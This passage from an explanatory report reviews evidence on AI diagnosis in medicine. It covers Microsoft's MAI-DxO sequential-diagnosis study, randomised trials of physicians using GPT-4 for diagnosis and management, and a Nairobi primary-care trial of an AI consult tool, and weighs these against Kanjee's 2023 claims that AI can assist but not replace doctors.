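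Much of the disagreement comes from what each team asked for and how it scored the answer. A CPC supplies most of the evidence at once, and a model that lists the exact diagnosis can get a full Bond score even if it leaves out several dangerous alternatives. Rao and colleagues assessed the early differential separately from the final answer, so a model can do well on one study's measure and badly on the other's.

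Studies by Kanjee's colleagues show similar signs of weakness. When Buckley and colleagues revealed CPCs one event at a time, o3's list included the correct diagnosis in only 27% of cases after the first event. o1-preview had no significant lead in naming cannot-miss diagnoses, which is the closest measure of whether an early list is complete. In the emergency room test, o1's lead was largest at triage, which is evidence against such a weakness. But that test also rewarded finding the one true diagnosis, so it does not show that the rest of o1's list was sound.

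### Diagnosis one step at a time

The most recent peer-reviewed study on the journal's cases is Microsoft's study of its MAI-DxO system, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on over 300 difficult cases, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint on the system, explains how the test works. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient and must decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. A separate language model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If someone orders a test that the original article never mentioned, this model invents a plausible result, because a blank answer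 would reveal that the test was unhelpful. At the end, the participant must give a single diagnosis, which is stricter than allowing a list of ten. Starting with so little information also removes much of the help that a complete case summary provides.

MAI-DxO makes one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to wasteful spending and a fifth checks for mistakes. In the preprint, MAI-DxO mainly cut costs or mainly raised accuracy, depending on its setup. Used alone, o3 was correct in 78.6% of cases, at an estimated cost of $7,850 each. With MAI-DxO, it reached 79.9% for $2,397 in one version and 85.5% for $7,184 in another set up for maximum accuracy.

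In the *Science* paper, MAI-DxO was correct in 83% of the 304 cases, compared with 22% for general physicians without reference materials and 36% for those who could use textbooks and the internet, according to Park Jeong-min's *의사보다 낫네* (2026), a Korean news report. On a separate set of American emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. It performed best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and much of the improvement came from the underlying models, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese report.

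The physicians in the comparison were again generalists, although specialists or whole teams would normally handle such cases. MAI-DxO's lead over specialists would probably be much smaller, because o3 only matched the journal's experts in the CaBot study. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) pointed out that the simulation also could not show whether patients would fare better. Microsoft has partnered with Beth Israel Deaconess, Kanjee's hospital, to study the system with real patients.

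## Does AI help doctors diagnose, as Kanjee suggested it could?

When the GPT-4 study appeared in June 2023, Kanjee called generative AI "a promising potential adjunct to human cognition in diagnosis", but said that chatbots could not replace a trained medical professional (Medical Xpress, 2023). He added that the technology might broaden or refine doctors' thinking, and that researchers still had to work out its best uses, its limits and the privacy problems it raised.

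The statement contains two testable claims: that AI helps doctors diagnose, and that it cannot diagnose without them. The 2023 study tested neither, because no doctor used GPT-4's lists to reach a diagnosis.

Kanjee does not seem to have later given an interview or talk, or written an article of his own, on AI. His Harvard Medical School profile lists AI and large language models among his clinical and educational interests, and he has co-authored three randomised trials of doctors using GPT-4. Each trial has 16 to 18 authors, so its conclusions are shared.

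### Doctors with and without GPT-4

The first trial was *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). It came out of the AI Research and Science Evaluation (ARISE) network, which Handler calls a "coast-to-coast" collaboration (*Can GPT-4 Improve Diagnostic Reasoning?*, 2024). Ethan Goh is executive director of Stanford ARISE (Society of Hospital Medicine, *Rapid Clinical Updates*).

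In late 2023 the team recruited 26 attending physicians and 24 residents, nearly all in internal medicine, through Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess and the University of Virginia. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. They had an hour to work through up to six unpublished cases based on real patients. The team replaced phrases that would give the answer away, so "livedo reticularis", for example, became a purple, red, lacy rash.

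For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. For example, a doctor would earn a point for naming a clot in the lung if it was plausible, and more for noting that a swollen calf supported it. Of the 19 points available, up to 12 were for findings for and against the diagnoses and only 2 were for the final diagnosis. The scorers did not know which doctors had used GPT-4.

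Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a gap of about half a point out of 19. After adjusting for differences between doctors and cases, scores were 2 percentage points higher with GPT-4, with a 95% interval from 4 points lower to 8 points higher. That rules out a large benefit on this scale but not a modest one. The odds of a final diagnosis that was at least partly correct were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, but the interval was 0.9 to 4.0. The trial may therefore have been too small to detect a real improvement in final diagnoses, the part of the score that matters most to patients.

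The team also gave the six cases to GPT-4 alone, three times each. Its median score was 92%, and it scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without AI (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

### Why access was not enough

The doctors would have scored far higher if they had copied out GPT-4's answers to the team's prompt. The trial collected little data on why they fell short. All 22 doctors whose chat logs survived had used the model, so they had not just ignored it. Doctors who already used such tools more than once a month seemed to gain 5 points from the model, and the others roughly none, but chance could explain that difference.

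Goh and colleagues suspected that prompting was to blame. The team had refined its own prompt over several attempts, while the doctors had no training in prompting. Handler reports that many of them treated GPT-4 like a search engine. A doctor who asks it only for the causes of a low platelet count gets a competent answer, but one that doesn't take the rest of the case into account. Doctors' trust in the model may also have mattered. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests that doctors may also have stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. It notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

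A later trial came closer to testing the first one. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues, again including Kanjee, gave 70 doctors the same six cases and a version of GPT-4 set up for the task. The doctors pasted in the whole case, and the model had standing instructions to make its own assessment, compare it with the doctor's, and comment on where they agreed and disagreed. One group saw the model's opinion first. The other answered unaided, then consulted the model and could revise their answers.

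Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, and those who consulted it second averaged 82%, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources. This is good evidence that the way doctors use a model matters, and it's the best support among the three trials for Kanjee's idea of AI as an adjunct to diagnosis. But the 75% came from the second group's answers before they saw the AI's opinion, so some of that group's improvement could have come from looking at the case again. The comparison with the AI-first group avoids this problem. The doctors were also more used to AI than those in the 2023 trial, so better instructions may not explain all of the difference between the two trials' results.

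The transcripts also showed a weakness in the second-opinion design. The model was instructed to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but those answers seem to have influenced it anyway. A doctor who has missed something needs an independent opinion, and a model influenced by the doctor's answers is less likely to give one.

### Deciding what to do next

The third trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025), dealt with management, meaning the choice of tests and treatment. Kanjee, a co-author, helped design the study and interpret the data, and was on the panel that wrote the cases.

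Management questions often have several defensible answers. In the paper's example, a 2-centimetre nodule found by chance in the upper part of a hospital patient's lung has a high chance of being cancer, but the right response depends on the patient. A doctor might order an immediate biopsy for someone unlikely to come back, or repeat scans for someone with a short life expectancy. Panels of five experts therefore drew up long lists of reasonable answers to each case and awarded points for them, so a score of 40% isn't a failing mark.

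The team randomly assigned 92 doctors to work with or without GPT-4 on up to five cases, which revealed new information in stages. Doctors with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2). Those with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case.

In the preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), the team acknowledged that doctors with GPT-4 might have scored better only because they wrote more. In the published version, the team adjusted for the length of the answers, and the advantage shrank to 3.7 points. When it adjusted for time instead, the advantage was 5.4 points. GPT-4 therefore probably improved the content of the answers as well as making them longer.

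The better answers were not clearly safer, however. The scoring did not penalise mistakes, so Rodman separately rated every response for possible harm without knowing who had used GPT-4. He judged that 7.7% of responses with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it could cause severe harm or death. In the hospital's press release, *Better Together*, Mitchell (2025) nevertheless wrote that doctors using chatbots "made safer decisions".

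*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another review, suggests that GPT-4 helped here but not in the diagnosis trial because of differences in the task, the available information, the scoring or the way doctors used the model. The scoring seems a likely cause. When a long list of reasonable actions can earn points, a doctor can score higher by adding a suggestion from GPT-4 to an existing plan, but correcting a wrong diagnosis requires giving it up.

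In the management trial, doctors with GPT-4 also scored 12.1 points higher on the diagnostic questions, so the two trials don't simply show that AI helps with management but not diagnosis. Their main results may not conflict much, since their confidence intervals overlap and the diagnosis trial was smaller, though a point on one trial's scale is not equivalent to a point on the other's.

### A trial with patients

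These trials measured written answers, so they could not show whether patients benefit. A trial at Penda Health, a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi, tracked patients' outcomes. Most primary care there comes from clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The tool, AI Consult, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It read the notes as an officer entered them and offered advice without being asked, so officers did not need to be skilled at prompting.

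An earlier study in the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), covered 39,849 visits and found that clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an almost identical version of the tool, and analysed the results of 9,347 patients.

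Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Some of this improvement may reflect better record-keeping, because the experts were judging notes. The tool did not measurably change correct antibiotic use or the diagnosis of high blood pressure or childhood malnutrition.

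Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. But the two groups of officers were spread unevenly across the clinics; at one, the analysis included 585 patients seen without the tool and only 90 seen with it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported this as a 23% decrease, which readers could mistake for a fall in the raw rate. The trial did not establish a benefit to patients. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, because failures are rare in primary care.

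The officers also did not follow much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had issued its most serious kind of alert, and rated the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers followed it fully in only 19.5% and partly in another 57.3%. The experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases. Automatic advice may solve the prompting problem, but clinicians still have to recognise when the advice is right.

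Kanjee's first claim has therefore held up in part. AI can improve clinicians' written reasoning and the diagnoses they record, especially when the tool is designed to fit their work. None of these studies has yet shown that patients recover better as a result.

### Can AI replace the doctor?

His second claim looks less well supported than it did in 2023, at least for written cases. Doctors with AI did not outscore the AI alone in any of the three trials, based on median scores in the diagnosis trial and average scores in the other two.

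| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, ordinary GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Diagnosis, purpose-built GPT-4 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Management, ordinary GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |

For the purpose-built tool, the two scores with AI depend on whether the doctor consulted it second or first, and the paper gives both figures for the AI alone. The gaps between assisted doctors and the AI in the last two rows could be due to chance, but no row shows any sign that a doctor's judgement improved on the model's own performance. Newer models have since widened the lead over unaided doctors, and in the emergency room comparison o1 matched or beat two attendings without a doctor's help.

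Goh and colleagues still warned against using LLMs for diagnosis without a physician's oversight. As with the CPCs, clinicians had already gathered and summarised the information in the study's cases. Jason Hom, a Stanford hospitalist and co-author, told Handler that, by contrast, a doctor admitting a patient at two in the morning has to piece the story together from the patient, relatives and ambulance crew. The later management paper was slightly more favourable to AI working alone, mentioning its potential "in certain clinical scenarios".

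Oversight also depends on doctors being able to spot bad suggestions. In the Nairobi trial, experts rated about 4% of the serious alerts as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. If doctors come to rely on AI, they may lose the skill to catch such errors. Rodman has raised this concern about trainees, according to James in *The Hospitalist*, and his practice now expects them to attempt a case before turning to AI. He is also running a randomised trial of Dr. CaBot.

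Kanjee's claim is still reasonable for a doctor's whole job, which includes finding information as well as interpreting it, but it is too strong for the task of reading a prepared case and naming the likely diagnosis. None of these trials let an AI care for patients without a clinician, so they don't show how much of the rest of the job AI could take over.
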